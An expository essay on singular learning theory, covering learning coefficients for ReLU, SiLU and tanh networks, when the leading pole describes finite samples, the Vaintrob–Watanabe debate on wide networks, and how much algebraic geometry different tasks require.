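That explanation is doubtful, because the inequality requires only that $K$ have continuous second derivatives. $K$ then grows quadratically in as many directions as the Hessian's rank, and the inequality follows. At the first of the five parameters, all outgoing weights of the last hidden layer are zero. Near this parameter, in the networks with one hidden layer of $H$ units, $K$ is comparable to the squared length of the outgoing weight vector. Both $2\lambda$ and the rank therefore equal $H$ for both ReLU and GELU, so an estimate of $2\lambda$ clearly below $H$ would be a sampling error.

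At the other four parameters, some ReLU units have zero incoming weights. Scaling a small displacement of all the zero weights by $s$ multiplies $K$ by about $s^2$, but $K$ is not a quadratic form, so it has no Hessian there. The experiment therefore does not show that the inequality fails for ReLU.

### Replacing ReLU or studying it

Some researchers think the problem can be avoided. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* notes that SiLU networks perform competitively on standard benchmarks and concludes that ReLU's lack of analyticity is "probably not fundamental". Muta and Imaizumi likewise point to the wide use of GELU. Replacing ReLU with either of these analytic activations lets the theorems apply, under the usual conditions on the inputs.

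The experimental evidence for replacing ReLU with the steep SiLU function $x/(1+e^{-100x})$ is weaker than it looks. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* estimated $\lambda$ for networks with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters, using 1,000 samples. For true functions with three, four and five active units, the estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 with ReLU, and 0.522, 0.539 and 0.556 with SiLU.

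With five active units, the exact ReLU value is $\lambda=8$: each unit has its own kink and contributes $\frac32$, and the output bias contributes $\frac12$. The paper says a quadratic loss would give this value, and infers from the low estimate that $K$ is not quadratic near $W_0$. But the Hessian has rank 16 at every optimal parameter, so $\lambda$ cannot be below 8.

The estimates are close to $\frac12$, the coefficient of a model in which only the output bias matters. The sampler probably found such a model. It used a prior with standard deviation 50 and a likelihood raised to a power of about 0.1. Ignoring all hidden units lowers the logarithm of this tempered likelihood by less than 10, whereas the parameters that fit even one hidden unit accurately make up a tiny fraction of the prior mass. If so, the agreement between ReLU and SiLU shows only that both samplers left the hidden units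 unused.

ReLU and SiLU networks have different exact learning coefficients. SiLU has no scaling symmetry, so the network with five active units is regular near each optimum and has $\lambda=10.5$, compared with 8 for ReLU. For the single unit with positive bounded inputs, the SiLU function $x/(1+e^{-\tau x})$ gives $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$ however large $\tau$ is, but ReLU, its limit as $\tau\to\infty$, gives $\lambda=0$.

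This is a reason to treat inactive units and the scaling symmetry as part of the subject. At $\tau=100$ and a pre-activation of $-1$, the SiLU output is about $-e^{-100}$, so distinguishing it from zero would take roughly $e^{200}$ samples. At a pre-activation of $-3$, GELU outputs about $-0.004$, which takes about 100,000 samples to detect at noise variance 1. With fewer samples, a unit that is nearly switched off adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the ReLU volume describes the penalty better than the analytic network's coefficient does.

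## When the leading pole describes a finite sample

A sample of size $n$ depends on the prior volume near $\varepsilon=1/n$, so the pole at $-\lambda$ describes that sample only if the limiting behaviour has already set in there. To check, we can compute the slope of $\log V$ against $\log\varepsilon$, which tends to $\lambda$. For $a^2b^2$ on the unit square, $V=\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+L)$ with $L=\log(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)$, so the slope is

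$$\frac{d\log V}{d\log\varepsilon}=\frac12\left(1-\frac1{1+L}\right).$$

The table compares it with two other functions on the same square.

| $\varepsilon$ | $a^2b^2$ | $a^2b^4$ | $x^2+10^{-8}y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.349 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.411 | 0.237 | 0.500 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.437 | 0.246 | 0.502 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.466 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| $10^{-24}$ | 0.483 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
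| Limit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first column converges slowly because the multiplicity $m$ contributes a factor $(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ to the volume, which lowers the slope by about $(m-1)/\log\frac1\varepsilon$. For $a^2b^2$, the slope comes within 1% of its limit only at $\varepsilon\approx10^{-86}$.

The second function has $m=1$ but another pole at $-\frac12$, and its volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}-\varepsilon^{1/2}$. Relative to the first term, the second shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The exponent is the distance between the poles, so when poles are closer together, the second term becomes negligible only at smaller $\varepsilon$.

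The third function is an ordinary quadratic bowl. Until $\varepsilon$ falls to $10^{-8}$, the condition $K<\varepsilon$ does not restrict $y$ at all, so the model behaves as if it had one parameter. For smaller $\varepsilon$ the volume is $\frac\pi4\cdot10^4\,\varepsilon$. The constant is large because $y$ is restricted only once $\varepsilon$ is this small, and it lowers the free energy by about 9 for every later $n$. In a large model, hundreds of directions can each become restricted at a different scale of $\varepsilon$.

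### A network that learns zero

Dmitry Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that this effect dominates in neural networks. His example is a network of 128 tanh units without biases,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{128}a_i\tanh(b_ix),$$

with 256 parameters, standard normal inputs and a true function of zero. He expands $f$ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthonormal for normally distributed inputs. With noise of variance 1, $K$ is half the sum of the squared coefficients $c_k^2$, and only odd $k$ occur because tanh is odd.

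For hidden weights between $-1$ and 1, the squares of these coefficients, $c_k^2$, fall roughly like $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$. The rate comes from the poles of tanh nearest the real axis, at $\pm i\pi/2$. The $k$-th coefficient, or mode, affects the posterior only when $nc_k^2$ is at least about 1, which requires $k<(\log n/\pi)^2$. We call modes that meet this condition visible.

Each visible mode imposes one equation on the parameters and adds at most about $\frac12$ to $\hat\lambda(n)$, the coefficient measured at sample size $n$. This gives Vaintrob's inequality,

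$$\hat\lambda(n)\le C(\log n)^2 .$$

Counting the odd modes suggests $C\approx1/(4\pi^2)$, so at a trillion samples $\hat\lambda$ would be at most about 19.

Vaintrob says that a careful version is easy to prove. For the free energy, a short proof gives the outgoing weights a standard normal prior and integrates over them first, with the hidden weights fixed. The integral is Gaussian and equals $\det(I+nG)^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ contains the averages $\mathbb{E}[\tanh(b_ix)\tanh(b_jx)]$. Jensen's inequality and Hadamard's bound on determinants then give

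$$-\log\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw\;\le\;\frac12\sum_{k\text{ odd}}\log(1+nS_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the expected sum, over the 128 units, of the squared $k$-th Hermite coefficient of $\tanh(b_ix)$. Modes with $nS_k$ well below 1 add almost nothing, and the whole sum grows like $(\log n)^3$.

Vaintrob conjectures that the upper bound also gives the correct growth, so that before the limit $\hat\lambda$ is quadratic in $\log n$ and the free energy is cubic. He tested this by sampling parameters at a range of temperatures, with $n$ as the inverse temperature. He computed the infinite-data loss by numerical integration, so the experiment tests the geometry of $K$ without noise from finite data. The measured $\hat\lambda$ followed the quadratic law, although he warns that sampling at low temperature is delicate and the measurement may be flawed.

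The post gives the limiting coefficient as 64. If all the outgoing weights are zero, the 128 hidden weights are free, so $\lambda\le\frac{128}2$, and Vaintrob took this bound to be exact. Reaching 64 would require 128 visible odd modes, up to $k=255$, and so about $e^{\pi\sqrt{255}}\approx6\times10^{21}$ samples. He concludes that the singularity cannot explain the network's behaviour at any realistic sample size.

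### What the correction changes

Benjamin Gerraty pointed out in the comments that the true limit is far below 64, and Sumio Watanabe emailed Vaintrob with the same correction. The exact formula for tanh units gives $\lambda=\frac{260}{46}\approx5.65$.

The value 64 belongs to a different model, in which the hidden weights stay fixed at random values and only the outgoing weights are learned. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) shows that this model's coefficient is half its number of units. If the network also learns its hidden weights, they can shrink, which hides the higher modes and makes more parameters nearly optimal.

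Vaintrob accepted the correction but replied that the fundamental issue remains, because his bound on the free energy does not depend on the value of $\lambda$. He is right about the bound, but the sample size he drew from it changes a great deal. A coefficient of 5.65 requires only 12 visible odd modes, up to $k=23$, and $e^{\pi\sqrt{23}}$ is about 3.5 million. So for this network, counting modes rules out the limiting value only below a few million samples. The estimate $\hat\lambda$ may still reach its limit much later, since the count only bounds it from above. The quadratic law must eventually fail as $\hat\lambda$ approaches 5.65, so extrapolating it to a plateau at 64 is a mistake.

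At a million samples, the free energy bound shows that the leading term $\lambda\log n$ overstates the penalty even with the corrected coefficient. With hidden weights uniform between $-1$ and 1, the sum is roughly 50, while the leading term is about 78 with the correct $\lambda$ and 884 with 64. The overstatement is therefore at least half with the correct coefficient and a factor of at least 17 with the wrong one. Near a billion samples, the bound reaches $5.65\log n$ and no longer shows any overstatement with the correct coefficient.

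For wider networks the required sample size grows again. With $H$ units, $\lambda$ is about $\frac12\sqrt H$, so the limit needs about $\sqrt H$ visible odd modes and

$$n\gtrsim e^{\pi\sqrt2\,H^{1/4}}.$$

The uncorrected coefficient would have given a threshold of $e^{\pi\sqrt{2H}}$. The corrected threshold grows much more slowly, but it is still about $2\times10^{19}$ at a width of 10,000. Vaintrob's conclusion therefore still holds for wide networks of this kind, although his example no longer proves it.

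### Activation functions and inputs

Gerraty also objects that the argument requires $\lambda$ to grow with the width. In a linear network with one input, one output and a true slope of zero, the only equation is $\sum a_ib_i=0$, so $\lambda=\frac12$ for every width. According to theorems by Aoyagi that Gerraty cites, $\lambda$ can also be independent of width for a linear network followed by a softmax, and for ReLU networks. In these cases, the sample size required to reach the limit need not grow exponentially with the width.

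In his post, Vaintrob had already made exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear models, for shallow quadratic models, and for models with up to about 20 parameters. But he also wrote that the argument applies to any analytic activation function, which is too broad. In his reply, he agreed about linear networks and added that networks whose activations have sparse Taylor series have similarly low learning coefficients.

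For a network with 128 units, one input and one output, the budget rule in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* has a budget of 128 and gives the exact learning coefficient for tanh, 5.65. For SiLU, whose series has terms of degree $1,2,4,6,\dots$, it gives an upper bound of 5.9. For a series with only the degrees $1,4,9,16,\dots$, the bound is 3.4, and it grows like the cube root of the width instead of the square root.

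Two models with the same $\lambda$ can need very different sample sizes before the leading pole describes their behavior. Sine units generate the same ideal as tanh units near zero, but their modes shrink faster. The table uses hidden weights of size 1 and keeps only the main factor in each decay law. For uniform inputs, Legendre polynomials replace Hermite polynomials.

| Units and inputs | Squared size of mode $k$ | $n$ at which 12 odd modes are visible |
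|---|---|---|
| tanh, standard normal inputs | $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$ | $3\times10^6$ |
| tanh, inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$ | $3.43^{-2k}$ | $4\times10^{24}$ |
| sine, standard normal inputs | $1/k!$ | $3\times10^{22}$ |

Vaintrob's example is the mildest of the three because normally distributed inputs are occasionally large, and tanh is far from a low-degree polynomial there. Larger hidden weights make the modes visible sooner.

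ReLU has a kink, so its modes shrink only like a power of $k$, and the exponential argument does not apply. But with one input and no biases, any number of ReLU units can produce only combinations of $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. If all the hidden weights are positive, one equation remains, and $\lambda=\frac12$ for every width.

### Many inputs

Watanabe views singularities in wide networks more favourably than Vaintrob does, and infers that they remain essential however wide the network is. He bases this on a comparison between training only the outgoing weights, a regular problem, and training all the weights, a singular one. For one input and one output with a true function of zero, the expected prediction error is $H/(2n)$ in the first case and at most about $\sqrt H/(2n)$ in the second.

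His derivation also shows when the first formula applies. With hidden weights fixed, the prediction error is approximately

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{n\nu_h}{1+n\nu_h},$$

where the $\nu_h$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix $G$ from the free energy bound. Only eigenvalues well above $1/n$ count in full. With one input, most of the 128 eigenvalues are extremely small, so having many more samples than units is not enough to reach $64/n$.

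A network with many inputs does not need such high degrees. With 100 inputs there are 171,700 cubic monomials, far more than the 10,000 hidden units in Watanabe's largest example. For that example, which also has 100 outputs, he gives errors of about $500{,}000/n$ with fixed hidden weights and at most $13{,}737/n$ with learned ones. The second figure comes from an approximation that, for this many inputs, holds only at much larger widths. His exact expression for the bound gives $170{,}000/n$, and so does the budget rule. Learning the hidden weights still reduces the limiting error to about a third or less, and the calculation uses only terms of degree one and three.

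Vaintrob expects higher-dimensional data to widen the gap between theory and practice. For exponentially small modes, this count suggests that such data narrows the gap, although it does not show how soon either network reaches its limit.

### Approximate singularities

Vaintrob's second objection does not depend on the tanh example. In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he notes that the theorem requires the infinite-data loss to be exactly singular. A small error in the architecture or the data can destroy the singularity and change the limit.

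An approximate singularity can be accurate enough to describe a finite sample. If the true slope in $y=abx$ is $10^{-4}$ instead of zero, the difference is undetectable with fewer than about $10^8$ samples, and $a^2b^2$ describes the volume at those sample sizes. This works because the slope is much smaller than the other scales in the problem.

Vaintrob argues that trained networks often lack such a gap. He considers approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, where the theory's prediction depends on which singular values are zero. In trained networks, the $i$-th singular value in the bulk falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. With $n$ samples, a singular value $s$ matters once $ns^2$ exceeds about 1. For $\alpha=0.4$ and a million samples, roughly the first 30 million singular values matter, so none in a matrix of ordinary size counts as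 zero.

He still expects singularities to matter at particular, fairly coarse scales and in low-dimensional parts of a model, such as the Fourier modes that networks use for modular addition. He also considers $\hat\lambda$ a sound measure of degeneracy at the scale where it is measured, but objects to calling it the learning coefficient because its value may have little to do with a singularity.

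Measuring $\hat\lambda$ over a range of $n$ can show that it has not reached its limit, because the values keep drifting. A plateau is weaker evidence that it has, since the slope for $x^2+10^{-8}y^2$ stays near $\frac12$ up to about ten million samples before it rises to 1.

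## How much algebraic geometry each task needs

Many people who use singular learning theory never have to resolve a singularity. How much geometry they need depends on what they want to do.

| Task | Needed | Safe to skip | Mistake that skipping invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating λ by sampling | The volume definition | All algebraic geometry | Taking the estimate for the exact coefficient |
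| Reading the theorems | Charts, Jacobians, normal crossing form | The proof of Hironaka's theorem | Losing track of exponents |
| Computing exact values | Ideals, blow-ups, Newton polyhedra | Random processes on function spaces | Applying λ to data for which the free energy formula fails |
| Extending the theory | Function-valued analytic maps, empirical processes, real analytic geometry | General complex algebraic geometry, positive characteristic | Citing complex theorems that fail over the real numbers |

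### Estimating by sampling

The sampling estimator uses only losses near a trained parameter. Zach Furman's *Singular learning theory: exercises* derives the estimator from the free energy using calculus, without charts.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who applies the theory to deep learning, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he was at first extremely pessimistic about this approach. He doubts that anyone will ever sample the posterior of a large network accurately. But he was surprised by how closely the estimates matched the exact values in deep linear networks, and he now thinks that $\lambda$ may depend only on features of the posterior that a crude sampler can pick up. For language models there are no exact values to check the estimates against, and he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size.

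Changes in the estimate can also mislead if the sampler's error varies with the region it explores. In the networks with repeated weights, the exact coefficient fell by a factor of 31 between depths 1 and 5, while the estimate fell by a factor of about 110. These were separate models rather than stages in one model's training, but they show that the error need not be a constant factor.

Pepin Lehalleur notes that the standard estimator does not recover the multiplicity $m$. It extracts $\lambda$ from a quantity whose random error, of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, is much larger than the term $(m-1)\log\log n$ when $n$ is large.

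### Reading the theorems

To follow the proofs, a reader has to track an integral from $W$ to the resolved space and back. This takes charts, the Jacobian and the normal crossing form, but not the induction that proves Hironaka's theorem. In *Overview of Watanabe's Bayes*, the first chapter of the textbook *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan*, Suzuki (2023) reassures statisticians that the theory uses only a very small portion of algebraic geometry. In Suzuki's account, the purpose of the theorem is to reach normal crossing form in each chart, not to remove singular points. Suzuki also treats statistical regularity and geometric non-singularity as unrelated.

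This advice makes sense because $K$ is never negative, so its first derivatives vanish at every interior optimal parameter. Each such parameter is therefore a singular point of $K$ in the geometer's sense, even in a regular model. But "unrelated" is slightly too strong. A regular model has only one optimal parameter, so a model whose set $W_0$ crosses itself or has a cusp cannot be regular.

A reader who takes Hironaka's theorem as given still has to track the exponents correctly. For $K=x^2+y^2$, Suzuki finds coordinates with $K=v^2$ and a Jacobian proportional to $|v|$. In the notation $K=v^{2k}$ with Jacobian proportional to $|v|^h$, this means $k=1$ and $h=1$, so $\lambda=(h+1)/(2k)=1$. Suzuki mistakenly uses $k=2$ and gets $\lambda=\frac12$. The error can be found from the volume definition alone, because the disk where $K<\varepsilon$ has area $\pi\varepsilon$, which gives $\lambda=1$.

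### Computing exact values

The geometry becomes difficult when the task is to find an exact learning coefficient. Murfet recalls that progress used to require about one PhD student per model, along with some "hardcore algebraic geometry". Removing the model's symmetries and counting the remaining parameters is a tempting shortcut.

Murfet calls generic symmetries boring. ReLU's scaling symmetry, for example, looks the same almost everywhere in parameter space, and if such symmetries were the only degeneracy, one could divide them out. He is interested in how the amount of degeneracy differs between solutions, so that Bayesian learning has to trade degeneracy against accuracy. He adds that "symmetry" is not really a sufficient concept.

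One of Furman's exercises supports him. It uses a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\theta^3$. Different values of $\theta$ always give different distributions, so there is no symmetry to remove. But when the true mean is zero, $K=\frac12\theta^6$ and $\lambda=\frac16$, a third of the regular value. In the interview, Murfet defines degeneracy as different parameters giving the same model. This example falls outside that definition, so one also has to check whether the Fisher information vanishes.

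Dividing out a symmetry can give the wrong $m$ even when it gives the right $\lambda$. In $y=abx$ with a true slope of zero, only the product $c=ab$ matters, and $K$ is proportional to $c^2$. The correct values are $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$. Using $c^2$ alone gives the same $\lambda$ but $m=1$, because it leaves out a logarithm in the prior on $c$. If $a$ and $b$ are uniform on the unit interval, $c$ has density $\log(1/c)$, which is infinite at zero.

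Someone who only wants $\lambda$ can ignore the random process $\xi_n$, but applying $\lambda$ to data can then lead to errors. In Watanabe's example of normal distributions whose means follow a circle, the pole of $\zeta$ is easy to find but doesn't correctly predict the free energy.

### Extending the theory

Proving new theorems takes more analysis than algebra. The log likelihood ratio has to be analytic as a map from parameters to functions of $x$, and its sample averages form an empirical process, a random function whose maximum the proof has to bound.

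Watanabe's fourteen-class graduate course, *Statistical Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2021), assumes calculus, complex analysis and probability. In the syllabus, Watanabe repeatedly warns that the course is "not an easy introduction". After an opening class, he spends two classes each on probability, algebraic geometry, hyperfunctions (a kind of generalised function) and probability on function spaces. Learning theory begins only in the tenth class, with the likelihood, followed by the partition function, the free energy and the generalisation loss.

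Hyperfunctions are needed because the density of states is the integral of $\delta(t-K(w))$ against the prior, where $\delta$ is Dirac's delta. Resolution turns $K$ into a monomial, for which this expression has an explicit expansion. Probability theory on function spaces then gives the limit of $\xi_n$. So algebraic geometry takes up two classes, and most of the steps from there back to statistics use analysis.

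These researchers can skip resolution in positive characteristic and most complex algebraic geometry, but they need to know where the complex theory stops applying. For example, a proof that fixes one parameter and bounds $\lambda$ from the smaller problem relies on a property of the complex threshold that the real threshold lacks.

### Could the volume definition replace the geometry?

Every task so far has used the volume $V(\varepsilon)$, which requires no algebra. We can use it to define $\lambda$ and $m$, to show that comparable divergences share them, and to bound the average free energy from above. It also leads to the sampling estimator. This raises the question of whether resolution is needed at all.

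The first obstacle is that $\lambda$ may not exist. If the prior is uniform on the unit interval and $K$ is the inverse of a continuous, strictly increasing function $V$ with $V(0)=0$ and $V(1)=1$, then $K(w)<\varepsilon$ exactly when $w<V(\varepsilon)$, so the prior volume is $V(\varepsilon)$. We can choose a $V$ that swings between $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ over longer and longer ranges of $\log\varepsilon$, in which case $\lambda$ does not exist. Even when $\lambda$ exists, it may be irrational. For example, $K=|w|^\pi$ has three continuous derivatives and $\lambda=1/\pi$.

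These cases have to be ruled out, and resolution does so when $K$ is analytic. The cell decompositions used for ReLU networks also prove that the power law holds with a rational exponent, but they too are geometry and are no easier to learn than resolution.

The noise is a more serious obstacle. Furman warns that knowing the mean of $K_n(w)$ at each fixed $w$ says nothing about quantities that depend on many parameters at once, such as the free energy. In the preface to *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), Watanabe lists four general formulas:

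- the standard form of the log likelihood ratio;
- the asymptotic free energy, with $\lambda$ from the largest pole;
- equations that predict generalisation errors from training errors without knowledge of the true distribution;
- a symmetry between the two kinds of error for maximum likelihood and similar point estimates.

Volume supplies the coefficient in the second formula. The other three concern fluctuations, and no amount of information about $V$ determines those.

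The model $y=abx$ with a true slope of zero shows that $V(\varepsilon)$ does not determine the singular fluctuation $\nu$. By symmetry, uniform priors on the unit square and on the square from $-1$ to 1 give the same $V(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$. But they give different values of $\nu$, and so different gaps of $2\nu/n$ between the expected prediction and training losses.

On the larger square, the posterior of the slope is asymptotically normal, which gives $\nu=\frac12$ and a gap of $1/n$. On the unit square, the slope cannot be negative, which cuts off part of the normal distribution and reduces its variance. Averaging over the noise then gives $\nu\approx0.20$ and a gap of about $0.40/n$. The predictions have the same expected error in both cases, $\lambda/n=1/(2n)$.

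In general, the average correction in WAIC is $2\nu$, and finding $\nu$ in theory requires the limiting process on the resolved space. Suzuki writes that algebraic geometry is no longer needed once $\lambda$ and $m$ are known, and gives the average correction as $2\lambda$. This value is right for the larger square but too large by a factor of about 2.5 for the smaller one. Users of WAIC need neither $\lambda$ nor $\nu$, because they estimate the correction from posterior samples.

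A resolution helps in finding exact values of $\lambda$, because volume estimates give upper bounds much more easily than lower bounds. It provides a finite list of charts to check, and without one it is hard to know whether every nearly optimal region has been found. Furman calls computing $\lambda$ numerically from the volume formula completely intractable, which is right except for models with only a handful of parameters.

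### An order of study

Watanabe presents the mathematics first, which suits people who want to prove theorems. Everyone else can begin with volumes, because each later topic then answers a question they have already met. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a sequence of explanatory posts, covers the background that Furman's exercises assume.

**Volumes.** For the normal model with mean $\theta^3$ and true parameter 0.1, the slope of $\log V$ against $\log\varepsilon$ is close to $\frac16$ while $\varepsilon$ is well above $5\times10^{-7}$ and changes to $\frac12$ below that. The exact coefficient is $\frac12$, but with fewer than about a million samples the model behaves as if the true parameter were singular. It helps to see this once in a case with a known answer before running a sampler.

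The task for charts and Jacobians is to blow up the origin for $x^2+y^2$ and correct the printed value of $\frac12$, then find the zeta function's largest pole and check it against the area of the disk.

**Ideals and blow-ups.** The rule for products of linear forms gives $\lambda=\frac13$ for $K=x^2y^2(x+y)^2$. Blow up the origin to find $m$. With $x=u$, $y=uv$, $K$ becomes $u^6v^2(1+v)^2$ with Jacobian $u$. Only the exceptional divisor has ratio $\frac13$, so $m=1$. Pepin Lehalleur's lecture slides print $m=3$, which is the number of lines through the origin. Polar coordinates settle it. Writing $K=r^6h(\theta)$, the area where $K<\varepsilon$ is approximately

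$$\frac12\,\varepsilon^{1/3}\int_0^{2\pi}h(\theta)^{-1/3}\,d\theta .$$

The integral is finite because $h$ has only double zeros, so no logarithm appears. Furman's exercise on two-layer linear networks is a good next step because it compares the directions that leave the function unchanged with Aoyagi and Watanabe's exact formula.

**Processes and open problems.** This stage needs charts but not Newton polyhedra, so it can come before or after the previous one. A first exercise is to derive the two values of $\nu$ above. The next step is an open problem from Levine about linear networks, which learn one component of their target at a time and pause near a saddle point before each. At a saddle the usual volume doesn't shrink to zero, because some nearby parameters have a lower loss. Levine asks for a replacement and suggests one candidate, the exponent of the volume where the loss is within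 $\varepsilon$ of its value at the saddle, above or below. The hope is that the right invariant rises as the loss falls.

For networks with two layers, that candidate is 1 at every saddle, however many components the network has learned, so it does not rise from one saddle to the next. The difference in loss changes sign near the saddle, so it vanishes on a hypersurface, which limits the exponent to at most 1. The Hessian of this difference at the saddle has at least one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so the exponent is also at least 1. With a single unit in each layer, the exponent falls from 1 at the saddle to $\frac12$ at the minimum.
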